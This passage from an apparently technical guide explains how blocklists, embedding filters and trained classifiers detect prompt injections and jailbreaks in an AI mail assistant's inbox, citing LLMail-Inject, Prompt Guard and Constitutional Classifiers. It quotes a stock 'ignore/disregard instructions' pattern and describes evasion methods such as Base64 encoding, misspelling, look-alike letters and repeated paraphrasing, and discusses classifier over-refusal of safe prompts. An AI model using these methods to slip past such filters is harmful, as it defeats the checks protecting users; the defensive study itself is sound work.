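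It is hard to say how often attackers send identical text. Only 208,095 of the 461,640 LLMail-Inject submissions were unique, so a filter that listed every email after its first appearance would have recognised about 55% of all submissions. But contestants often tried the same email against several defences, and there was no penalty for repeating it. An attacker who uses a fixed script on many targets might repeat emails just as often, but one whose first email is blocked has a reason to change it.

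Filigran's connector turns every PromptIntel prompt into exactly this kind of rule. dogesec proposed such rules but later concluded that they don't work for prompts, because an attacker can defeat them by changing the formatting or a few words.

Normalisation removes differences that don't affect the meaning before the filter computes the hash. A typical sequence is:

1. Convert the text to a standard Unicode form, which turns decorative and full-width letters into ordinary ones.
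2. Delete invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces.
3. Decode passages in common encodings such as Base64, and put the decoded text through all these steps as well.
4. Replace letters that look like Latin ones but come from other alphabets.
5. Change everything to lower case, and reduce each run of spaces or punctuation to one space.

These steps are almost as fast as the hash. Decoding has to come before the last step, because Base64 depends on capital letters and some punctuation. Decoding is worth including because language models can often read encoded text. Abdelnabi and colleagues' labelling model decoded one such email and correctly identified the instructions inside. Misspelling is harder to undo. One team in the contest's second phase reported that deleting letters and misspelling important words made its attacks work considerably more often. A filter could correct the spelling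 first, but it would also alter names and order numbers.

The fourth step would garble a genuine email in Russian or Greek, so the filter should apply it only to its own copy. The operator should remove invisible characters from the assistant's copy too, as with hidden text in spam, because some of them can spell out a hidden message that a language model may be able to read. In the second phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues similarly stripped incoming emails of the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

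### Keyword rules and regular expressions

A rule matches a feature that many versions of an attack share. It may be a keyword or a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. For example, a regular expression might match "ignore" or "disregard", then up to five other words, then "instructions". This pattern matches a huge number of sentences, so it can catch attacks that nobody has recorded word for word.

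It also matches a customer's message that says, "Please disregard my earlier instructions and deliver to the warehouse." Matching single keywords is worse. Hong and colleagues tested a simple baseline filter that removes listed words such as "bomb" and "kill". In a software company's mailbox, that filter would interfere with any email about killing a stalled process.

Rules miss attacks that avoid the expected words. Hong and colleagues' survey lists several common ways to do this, including synonyms, code words, translation, and splitting a request into innocent parts. An operator can add a rule for each new wording, but each new rule causes more false alarms.

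Most rules take well under a millisecond per message. However, some regular-expression engines become extremely slow when a badly written pattern meets certain inputs, and an attacker could send such an input to stall the filter. The operator can prevent this by using an engine whose running time grows linearly with message length, or by setting a time limit and quarantining any message that exceeds it.

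Writing about security triggers rules so often that Google used them only to select candidates in its scan of the web. Gemini then judged whether each suspicious passage fit the document's narrative or looked out of place, and people reviewed what remained. This suggests that the firm should quarantine messages that match a rule and examine them more closely, but can reject messages whose hash exactly matches that of a known attack.

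Even when a reviewer finds that the message is a genuine security bulletin, an assistant that confuses instructions with data might follow the attack quoted in it. The safest course is to let a person read the bulletin and give the assistant a copy without the quotation.

Some systems combine rules with slower methods. NOVA, another of Roccia's projects, lets an analyst combine keywords, a description of the meaning to look for, and a question for a language model in one rule. The NOVA rule in the PromptIntel record above detects requests for code that executes commands from a remote computer. It requires "socket", at least one of three related terms, and either "execute" or "send". Many ordinary network programs would meet those conditions, so the rule also requires a match in meaning or a positive answer from the language model. If the filter checks the keywords first, it can skip the slower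 checks for most messages.

### Embedding similarity with one threshold

A filter can also compare texts by their embeddings, usually by calculating their cosine similarity. For the embeddings *a* and *b* of a new message and a stored attack,

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|), and distance = 1 − similarity.

Here, *a* · *b* is the result of multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and |*a*| is the length of the vector *a*. Identical texts have a distance of 0. The filter calculates the message's distance to every stored attack and blocks the message if any distance is below a threshold shared by the whole list.

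*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) demonstrates the method with a small embedding model and a short bank of prompts. One prompt is an attempt to persuade the model to ignore its rules, while another is only a question about how to make a dangerous device. The second contains no jailbreak technique, so texts close to it will mostly be about dangerous devices, including safety training and news reports. Similarly, the firm's invoice injection is close to a real request from its accountant to forward the month's invoices. An embedding mainly captures what a text is about and carries much less information about whether the sender has the right to make the request.

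The method is affordable but slower than a rule. If the firm's 10,000 daily messages average 850 tokens, embedding them all costs about $1.10 a day at an assumed price of $0.13 per million tokens. It is slower because each message has to wait for the embedding model, which often runs on another company's servers.

Embeddings catch many paraphrases, but they miss attacks that don't resemble anything on the list. They can also miss a known attack in a long message, because the embedding then mostly reflects the harmless text around it. Comparing each paragraph separately lets the filter find the attack, but it requires more comparisons and gives every harmless email several chances to match. The filter also quarantines security bulletins that quote an attack, as it did with rules.

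False alarms can increase as the list grows, since a message needs to match only one entry. Suppose each entry wrongly matches one harmless message in 100,000. With 3,000 entries, the false alarm rate could be as high as 3%, or 297 of the firm's 9,900 harmless messages a day. The real figure would be lower, because similar entries tend to match the same messages.

Jaiswal and colleagues tested a keyword filter and an embedding filter against 74 attacks on each of six small open models. The keyword filter was the weakest of the five defences they tried. With it, one Llama model still gave harmful answers to about 42% of the attacks. With the embedding filter, the larger models did so for around 25% to 30%. Having a second language model review the answers worked best. These results rank the defences but don't show how many attacks each one stopped, because all 2,220 trials used a defence.

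Setting the threshold is the hardest part. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that a single threshold can only be set by measuring on separate test data, and that it ignores differences between the stored attacks. Rewording a short, specific command may barely change its embedding, while paraphrases of a long role-play story can have very different embeddings. A threshold strict enough for the command therefore misses most versions of the story, but loosening it to catch them blocks harmless messages similar to the command.

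### The conformal blocklist

For the second phase of LLMail-Inject, Abdelnabi and colleagues built a blocklist with a separate threshold for each attack. They call it a *conformal blocklist*, after conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use past measurements to guarantee an error rate for the next case. Let *k* be the number of paraphrases per attack and α the share of paraphrases that the operator is willing to miss. The operator prepares each stored attack *s* once:

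1. Have a paraphrasing engine, such as a language model with instructions to reword text, write *k* paraphrases of *s*.
2. Compute the embeddings and measure the distance from *s* to each paraphrase.
3. Sort the *k* distances from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate *r* = (1 − α)(*k* + 1), rounded up to a whole number. The threshold θ for this attack is the *r*-th smallest distance.

The filter then checks each new message *m*:

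5. Measure the distance from *m* to every stored attack.
6. Block *m* if its distance to at least one attack is less than or equal to that attack's own threshold.

Take *k* = 19 and α = 0.10. Then *r* = 0.90 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest distance. Suppose the 19 paraphrases of the invoice injection have these distances:

0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.17, 0.19, **0.22**, 0.31

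With a threshold of 0.22, the filter blocks a new message at a distance of 0.20 from the stored attack and lets through one at 0.25, unless another entry matches it. If a second attack has a threshold of 0.09, a message at a distance of 0.20 from that attack passes.

The method guarantees that a new paraphrase of *s* from the same engine has at most an α probability of getting past the filter. The new paraphrase and the 19 old ones all come from the same process, so when all 20 are sorted by distance, the new one is equally likely to be in any place. The filter misses it only if it is in one of the last two places, beyond the 18th smallest of the old distances, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

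The paper's description contains two errors. One is that its printed rule blocks a message when its distance is greater than or equal to the threshold, which would block everything unlike the known attacks and let exact copies through. Only the "less than or equal" in step 6 fits the stated guarantee. The error may come from the implementation, which measured cosine similarity, where a higher number means a closer match.

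The paper also says that the contest used α = 1 and that this makes the threshold the largest of the *k* distances, but by the paper's formula, α = 1 would make *r* zero and leave no threshold. To get the largest distance, α must be 1/(*k* + 1), or slightly more because of the rounding. With 19 paraphrases, α would be 0.05, so the filter would miss at most 5% of new paraphrases. In the example above, the threshold would rise to 0.31.

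In the contest, the list consisted of successful attacks from the first phase, and GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases. It failed to paraphrase some attacks, so Abdelnabi and colleagues pooled the distances from all the others to set one common threshold for those. If they used the largest distance there too, a single paraphrase that strayed far from its original would have raised the threshold for every attack without paraphrases.

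Even for paraphrases from the right engine, the guaranteed 10% miss rate is only an average over all the sets of 19 paraphrases that the engine might have produced. Some sets happen to lie unusually close to the original and give a threshold that is too small. For about 8% of entries, the filter would miss more than a fifth of later paraphrases. More paraphrases per entry would make the thresholds more consistent.

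The guarantee also covers only one attempt. If an attacker sends several paraphrases from the same engine, the chance that at least one lies outside the threshold is 1 − 342 / ((18 + *n*)(19 + *n*)) after *n* attempts. That is just over half after 8 attempts and 90% after 40. (Some of these paraphrases would match other entries or no longer work as attacks.)

An adaptive attacker doesn't have to use that engine. He can write in another language, use a different model, or keep whichever rewording gets past the filter. The 1-in-20 argument then fails because his messages no longer come from the same process as the stored paraphrases. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that the guarantee does not cover such attackers. Rewording also takes little effort. In the first phase, before the blocklist existed, one of the winning teams had a language model produce new versions of a working email and reported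 that about one in every 10 to 15 got past the defences.

Finally, the method sets no limit on false alarms. It bases each threshold only on attacks, so an attack with widely scattered paraphrases gets a large threshold even if many harmless emails fall within it. An operator should run the finished list on a few weeks of ordinary mail and inspect the entries that match most often.

The contest can't show how well the blocklist worked, because most of the other defences also changed in the second phase. One team reported that repeating its injection within an email made it less effective against the blocklist, perhaps because this moved the email's embedding closer to the stored attacks.

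### Removing and retiring entries

A blocklist is easy to correct because each block can be traced to a specific entry. The log can record which entry matched, where it came from and who added it. If a customer's order ends up in quarantine, a member of staff can look up the entry and narrow or delete it. They can first run the revised list on last month's mail to see which decisions would change. In a conformal blocklist, deleting one attack does not change the thresholds of the other paraphrased attacks. A blocklist is also predictable, because the same message gets the same verdict until someone changes the list or the software behind it. Embedding matches are harder to explain, because a distance of 0.12 from a stored attack does not show which words caused the match.

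The log should be for the operator only, since it would help an attacker reword the message.

A list of past attacks loses value if it isn't updated, because attackers adopt new wordings and developers train models to resist the old ones. Jaiswal and colleagues tested jailbreaks on undefended models and found that those from the most effective source worked 50% of the time, while those from one Reddit forum never worked. They conclude that some popular Reddit jailbreaks are outdated or that developers have fixed the weakness. The tests used only 73 prompts across all sources, so the rate for any one source depends on very few prompts.

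When an attack stops working on the assistant, its entry on the list still causes any false alarms it caused before, which is a reason to remove it. But the attack may work again if the operator changes the model. Jaiswal and colleagues found that the same 73 jailbreaks succeeded 67% of the time on one small model and only once on another. The operator should therefore archive removed entries and retest them whenever it switches models, especially to a smaller or cheaper one.

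Shared entries need an expiry date as well. According to a software library's documentation on pkg.go.dev, the STIX format has fields for the dates when an entry's validity starts and ends. The end date is optional, and dogesec's example leaves it out. If an entry turns out to be wrong, OASIS advises its creator to revoke it and recipients to delete every version they hold. Only the creator can issue a new version, so a firm that finds a mistake in someone else's entry can either publish a note about it or create a corrected entry that refers to the original. In the meantime, it has to disable the faulty entry locally and make sure the next automatic import doesn't switch it back on.

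## Detecting jailbreaks with trained classifiers

A blocklist can only catch attacks that resemble something on the list. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled messages can also flag an attack that nobody has recorded, provided the attack has enough in common with its training examples. Naive Bayes is a classifier of this kind, but it only counts words. Newer classifiers for jailbreaks and prompt injections also use word order and meaning.

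### From labelled messages to a threshold

The classifier trains on messages labelled 1 if they are attacks and 0 if they are harmless. The harmless messages matter as much as the attacks, because the classifier learns whatever separates the two groups. If every attack comes from one source and every harmless message from another, it may learn to recognise the source. This is a risk with public datasets, since 11 of the 17 that *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses to compare classifiers contain only attacks or only harmless text.

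The developer sets some messages aside for testing before training begins. Near-duplicates and messages from the same conversation have to stay on the same side of this split, or the test will partly measure how well the classifier memorised its training data. Nguyen, Le and colleagues therefore held back 11 whole conversations out of 158 in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026).

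A typical classifier turns each message into a list of numbers *x* and calculates a score *p* from it:

*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If *z* is 0, the score is 0.5, and if *z* is 3, the score is 0.95. Training looks for values of the weights *w* and the constant *b* that reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a score *p* is −log *p* if the message is an attack and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless. An attack with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most to it. After each small batch of examples, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

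A score of 0.9 does not mean that a message in the firm's mailbox has a 90% chance of being hostile. Training sets are often about half attacks, whereas attacks make up 1% of the firm's mail. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate for a half-and-half mix, the odds of 9 to 1 would shrink by a factor of 99 in the mailbox, which leaves a chance of about 8%. In practice the scores are rarely that accurate, so operators set the threshold by measurement:

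1. Collect harmless messages from the traffic that the filter will check, leaving out any that the developer used in training.
2. Score them and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Choose a tolerable false alarm rate. With 10,000 messages and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 100th highest score.
4. Measure the detection rate at that threshold on attacks that were also absent from training.

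Estimating a low false alarm rate requires a lot of mail. At 0.1%, only 10 of the 10,000 messages lie above the threshold, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The sample must also be free of attacks. If the firm used a day's unsorted mail, the 100 hostile messages in it might make up most of the 100 highest-scoring messages, and the threshold would be far too high. Someone should therefore check the highest-scoring messages for attacks before setting the threshold.

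The main designs differ in what they read and how they calculate the score:

| Design | Input | Computation | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text encoder | The message, in pieces of a few hundred tokens | A small language model fine-tuned on labelled messages | A score | Tens of milliseconds per piece on a graphics processor |
| Embedding with a simple classifier | The message | A general embedding model, then a small classifier | A score | Similar, but training is much cheaper |
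| Prompted judge | The message, a written policy and often the user's task | A large language model | A verdict or a score, sometimes with reasons | At least one call to a large model per message |
| Activation probe | The user's task and the message | The protected model, then a small classifier on its internal numbers | A score | Very little if the agent's model has to read the message anyway |

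### Small text encoders

An encoder is a language model that produces numbers describing a text instead of writing a reply, so it can be much smaller than a chatbot. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's original Prompt Guard, a multilingual encoder with 86 million parameters. Meta fine-tuned it to detect jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections as separate classes. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder itself as well as the final classification weights.

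*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) introduced Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters. It targets only explicit jailbreak techniques, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. The first Prompt Guard also targeted broader attempts to redirect an agent, which caused too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about what the user wanted.

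They compared the versions on a private collection of English attacks and harmless messages from sources that they had not used in training:

| Model | AUC | Detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 0.980 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

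AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate, is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless message. The first version has a slightly better AUC than its 86-million-parameter successor, but it misses almost four in five attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. This can happen when a little more than 1% of harmless messages score extremely high. These messages hardly affect the AUC, but keeping false alarms at 1% requires a threshold within their range of scores, and most attacks score below it. For a mailbox that receives few attacks, the detection rate at a low false alarm rate is much more informative than the AUC.

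Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 need little computing time. If the firm splits each 850-token message in two, the larger version takes about half an hour to process a day's mail on the graphics processor that Meta used, and the smaller version takes just over six minutes. But the smaller version is weaker in other languages. Its AUC on a machine-translated copy of the test was 0.942, compared with 0.995 for the larger version.

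Chennabasappa and colleagues also ran the larger version on recorded agent sessions from AgentDojo, a public test with 97 tasks. The classifier reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the task completion rate fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. The recordings contained one type of attack, and the researchers warn that Prompt Guard may not be enough on its own against more varied ones.

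### Embeddings with a simple classifier

A developer can also leave the text model as it is and train only a small classifier on its embeddings. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a filter of this kind that runs on the operator's own computers. It works in three stages:

1. A preprocessor looks for signs of disguise, including Base64 encoding, strings of noise at the end of a prompt, and stock framings such as a claim to be doing research. It decodes Base64 passages and marks them as decoded.
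2. An embedding model with 33 million parameters turns the result into 384 numbers.
3. A simple classifier converts these numbers into a score, and the filter blocks anything that scores 0.25 or more.

The researchers trained seven classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts from a collection of attacks on Anthropic's models and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests to chatbots. The test set had 2,568 harmful prompts from three other collections and 2,000 more harmless ones from AlpacaEval. The best classifier, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, detected 95.9% of the harmful prompts with a precision of 95.2%. Logistic regression, which only applies the formula for *p* to the 384 numbers, detected 94.7%. This suggests the embeddings already separate most harmful prompts from harmless ones.

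Calculating the embedding took 35 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor, and the fastest classifier took another 2 milliseconds. Delays elsewhere in the system brought the average for logistic regression to 53 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 300 milliseconds.

A classifier can depend heavily on preprocessing. In the Base64 test, the filter caught all 100 encoded harmful prompts when the preprocessor decoded them. Without decoding, it caught 7%, and the average score fell from 0.63 to 0.09, because the embedding of an encoded string carries almost none of its meaning. The published rule for finding Base64 is too broad, since it matches any four consecutive characters that Base64 allows, and almost every English sentence contains such a sequence. A practical version would require a much longer string and check that the decoded result is readable text.

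The best threshold also depended on the type of attack. At 0.25, the filter caught all 60 prompts with noise at the end, which scored 0.79 on average. It caught none of the 60 prompts from DrAttack, which breaks up a harmful request and hides the parts in an innocent frame. These scored 0.05 on average, and Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught them all without false alarms. They suggest using the lower threshold only when the preprocessor finds a framing typical of such attacks. Genuine students and researchers whose prompts match that framing would then face a stricter test than other users.

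Disguised requests plausibly score lower than blatant ones, but the threshold of 0.03 is not reliable enough to copy, because some of the published results contradict one another. Ahmed and colleagues state that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, yet a precision of 95.2% implies that more than 100 of the 2,000 harmless prompts scored at least 0.25. They also report that most DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. All the harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, so the tests provide little evidence about false alarms on business email.

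### A language model as judge

A general language model with a written policy can judge whether a message is a jailbreak, just as it can with spam, and it needs no training examples.

If the judge answers only "safe" or "unsafe", the operator has no threshold to adjust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, solve this by asking for a grade from 0 to 9. They ignore the digit that the model would write and use the probability it assigns to each digit. They do this twice, once asking how malicious the message is and once how benign, and combine the two average grades:

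score = ½ × malicious grade + ½ × (9 − benign grade)

Suppose the judge gives a 60% probability to a malicious grade of 7 and 40% to an 8, for an average of 7.4. If its average benign grade is 2.3, the score is ½ × 7.4 + ½ × (9 − 2.3) = 7.05. The operator can then set a threshold on held-out mail, as for any other classifier. Asking for both grades partly cancels out a model's tendency to grade everything high or low.

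Other judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to describe the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and then decide between them. The usual training loss is an average over every token in the output, so a one-token label that follows 300 tokens of reasoning accounts for only about 0.3% of the loss. Islam and colleagues therefore average the loss separately for the reasoning, the label and the other parts, then add the averages with chosen weights. Writing out the reasoning slows every verdict, which matters more for a chatbot than for an email filter.

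A judge can also examine what the agent is about to do. AlignmentCheck, another part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's goal. In Chennabasappa and colleagues' tests on the AgentDojo recordings, it reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, compared with 7.5% for Prompt Guard 2. The two together reduced it to 1.75%. AlignmentCheck alone also lowered the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%. It acts only after the hostile message has reached the agent, so it works as a second line of defence behind a message filter.

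Judges are the most expensive design. SelfGrader's two questions would raise the cost from the earlier estimate of $25 a day for reading the firm's mail once to $50, unless the provider discounts repeated text. A judge that follows the agent has to keep rereading the agent's growing record of work.

### Probes on the protected model's activations

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input, so it can detect how the protected model itself has interpreted a message.

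Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, developed a probe called TaskTracker to find instructions in retrieved text. For the firm's assistant, it would work like this:

1. Give the model the user's task, such as "summarise this email", and ask it to list the requests it is going to carry out. Save the activations at the last token of this prompt, before the model answers.
2. Do the same with the email added.
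3. Subtract the first set of activations from the second.
4. Feed the difference to a logistic regression, which scores how likely it is that the email contained an instruction.

If the email contains only information, the model's list of requests should stay the same. If the model takes an instruction in the email as a new request, that shows up in the difference, even if the model would not have carried out the instruction.

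Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on encyclopaedia paragraphs, some with an unrelated instruction inserted. The training data contained no jailbreaks or malicious instructions, yet the probe reached an AUC of at least 0.99 on all six models tested, on test data that included jailbreaks and malicious requests. They then compared paragraphs that contained an order to answer a question with paragraphs that only mentioned the same question. Probes on the early layers barely distinguished the two, with an AUC of about 0.6, but those on later layers reached 0.99. Making this distinction could help a filter avoid blocking the security bulletins that set off keyword rules.

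The probe did less well on a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, several languages and synthetic emails. Its AUC was 0.934, well above Prompt Guard 1's 0.728 but below the 0.959 of Prompt Shields, a commercial classifier trained on similar examples. After retraining on such examples, the probe reached 0.989. However, AUC can hide a poor detection rate at low false alarm rates, as it did for Prompt Guard 1.

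The training text may cause problems with business email, because encyclopaedia paragraphs contain far fewer requests than ordinary emails do. TaskTracker also treats every outside instruction as a fault, so it would raise an alarm even if the user had told the assistant to handle whatever a customer requests by email.

The probe needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an online service usually do not provide. If the operator runs the model itself, the logistic regression takes almost no computation. Asking the model to list its requests gives it more text to process, but Abdelnabi and colleagues found that this may not be necessary. Without this step, the probe could use activations that the agent's model calculates anyway.

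### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most extensive public tests of trained classifiers come from Anthropic, which uses them to keep its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the work of collecting examples by using a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids helping someone obtain restricted ones.

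A language model writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Other steps translate and reword them or combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and another model invents new attacks. The developers then fine-tune two language models on this data. One becomes an input classifier that checks the prompt. The other becomes an output classifier that rescores the answer after each token, so it can stop a harmful reply partway through. The developers can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating the training data again.

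Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on almost all forbidden questions. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports drew answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, though nine drew answers to more than six. One other seemed to succeed completely only because a programming error let users see up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

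The prototype was far too strict for everyday use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved system from a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest detection rate while keeping added refusals within set limits on two public collections of prompts. In automated tests on chemical weapons questions, the share of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts blocked rose from 14% to over 95%. The improved system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also blocked more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less than a larger Claude model prompted to act as a judge.

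The best figures come from two different systems and shouldn't be combined. The prototype faced thousands of hours of attacks. The improved version had the modest overhead and refusal rate, but it faced only automated tests. The estimate of added refusals is also rough, because they amount to only about 19 conversations.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could get a forbidden request past the input classifier by scattering it across a long, innocent-looking prompt. They could also have the model answer in disguised language that an output classifier could not recognise as harmful without the prompt. The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt.

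The exchange classifier was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute, so its developers added a first stage that used less compute and passed only about 10% of traffic to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the protected model's activations. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with around 8 billion for a small separate language model.

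Training a probe to score an answer while the model is still writing it is tricky because the label applies to the whole exchange. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one both begin with the same polite introduction. Ordinary cross-entropy would push the score for the introduction towards 0.5, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average *z* over the last 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position *t* by

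*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all positions)

If the averaged values of *z* at three positions are −3, −2 and 4, the third position receives 99.7% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the introduction a low score as long as it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalises any confident false alarm, which makes sense because a single alarm stops the answer.

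In the final system, the probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the two stages' values of *z* counted for 55% and 45% of the final result. Anthropic ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. Meanwhile, paid attackers tested all four systems with eight target questions each. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

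| System | Computing cost, with the earlier design as 100 | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. If the final system were as easy to break as the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of yielding one or none. Attempts by the same person are also not independent, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although they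 needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But in their own comparison, the earlier design refused only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two versions before it. A threshold set on one source of traffic can also produce a different refusal rate on another. The researchers set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the exchange classifier refused less than half that share of production requests.

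As they stand, these classifiers would do little to protect the firm's mailbox, because an instruction to forward invoices has nothing to do with weapons. But the firm could use the same method by writing a constitution that lists ordinary business requests and the kinds of instruction that outsiders should not give its assistant.

### False alarms from trigger words

A classifier can lower its training loss by giving a high weight to words that appear often in the attacks and rarely in the harmless training messages. It may then flag harmless messages because they contain those words. *XSTest* (2023) measures a similar fault in chatbots by giving them safe questions, such as how to blow up a balloon, that are worded like unsafe ones. Several models refused many of these questions, which the paper attributes to oversensitivity to certain words and phrases.

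NotInject, a test from *InjecGuard* (2024), applies the idea to filters for prompt injection. Its developers listed words much more common in known injections than in ordinary prompts and removed the irrelevant ones. They then used a language model to write harmless prompts containing one, two or three of the remaining 113 words, so any prompt a filter flags is a false alarm.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for several filters on this test, with 113 prompts at each level:

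| Filter | False alarms with one trigger word | False alarms with three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% |

Each prompt accounts for 0.9 percentage points, so most of these differences reflect only a few prompts. Only Granite's rise, from 2 false alarms to 12, is large. A perfect score can also mislead, since a filter that flags nothing would get one. A more useful test would pair each harmless prompt with an attack that contains the same words, and report false alarms and detections together.

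The usual remedy is to add harmless examples that contain the trigger words to the training data, so that the words alone no longer predict the label. The list of permitted content in Anthropic's constitution serves this purpose, and Sharma and colleagues consider it essential for limiting needless refusals. Even so, their improved system raised more false alarms on chemistry questions than on general traffic. The firm could add its security team's newsletters and its customers' polite requests to disregard an earlier order. It should then test the classifier on other newsletters, because it may have learned only to recognise the ones it trained on.

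### The same sentence in two emails

Better examples cannot fix every false alarm, because the same sentence can be harmless in one email and an attack in another. Suppose the firm's mailbox receives 100 emails that each consist of the sentence "Please forward this month's invoices to the address below." The accountant and colleagues who need the invoices sent 95 of them, and thieves sent the other 5. A classifier that reads only the text gives all 100 the same score, so it must either flag them all and raise 95 false alarms or flag none and miss 5 attacks. More training data will not help, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates the two groups.

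Suppose the filter can also check whether the firm has dealt with the sender before, and that all 5 thieves but only 10 of the other senders are strangers to the firm. If the filter flags the sentence only when a stranger sends it, it catches every attack and raises 10 false alarms.

This is why Meta gave Prompt Guard 2 a narrower task. An order to ignore all previous instructions is suspicious from almost anyone, so a classifier can often recognise it from the words alone. But whether a request for invoices is an attack depends on whether the sender has the authority to give the agent instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues likewise argue that the source of an instruction is what matters in a prompt injection, even if the instruction itself is harmless.

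What counts as a jailbreak also depends on the system's purpose. Nguyen and colleagues studied a training program in which medical students question a simulated patient. They counted a message as a jailbreak attempt if the student became unprofessional or tried to steer the conversation off the task. Asking the patient for jokes might meet that definition, though the same request would be normal in a general chatbot. Some of their classifiers also read earlier messages, since a single message may not show where the student is steering the conversation.

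The most useful context for the firm's assistant would be the sender's authenticated address and history, the task the user has set, and the action the assistant is about to take. The mail system should supply the sender's details in fields that the message cannot alter. Otherwise, an attacker could claim in the email body to be the finance director, and the classifier might treat the claim as fact.

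Context can still mislead the filter. If a thief takes over the accountant's real account, the text, authentication and sender's history all look normal, and the unfamiliar forwarding address may be the only clue.

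## Lists and classifiers compared: what each catches and misses

Blocklists and learned classifiers tend to fail on different messages. Five kinds of message bring out most of the differences.

### Five emails to the firm

Suppose the invoice injection on the firm's blocklist poses as a notice from the mail system. The firm also has a classifier that reads only the text of a message and that trained on several thousand injections, including this one. Then five emails arrive:

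- an exact repeat of the injection
- a paraphrase, with the same false notice and the same request in other words
- the known method with a new goal, in this case a similar false notice that asks for the staff's phone numbers
- a new method, in this case an email that gives no orders and only describes an invented company policy on where invoices go
- a harmless email that resembles the attack, namely the accountant's real request to forward the month's invoices

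| Email | Blocklist | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Catches it, because the hash matches | Usually catches it, because the training data included it |
| Paraphrase | A hash misses it; an embedding usually catches it, because the meaning has barely changed | Usually catches it, because the training data included many wordings |
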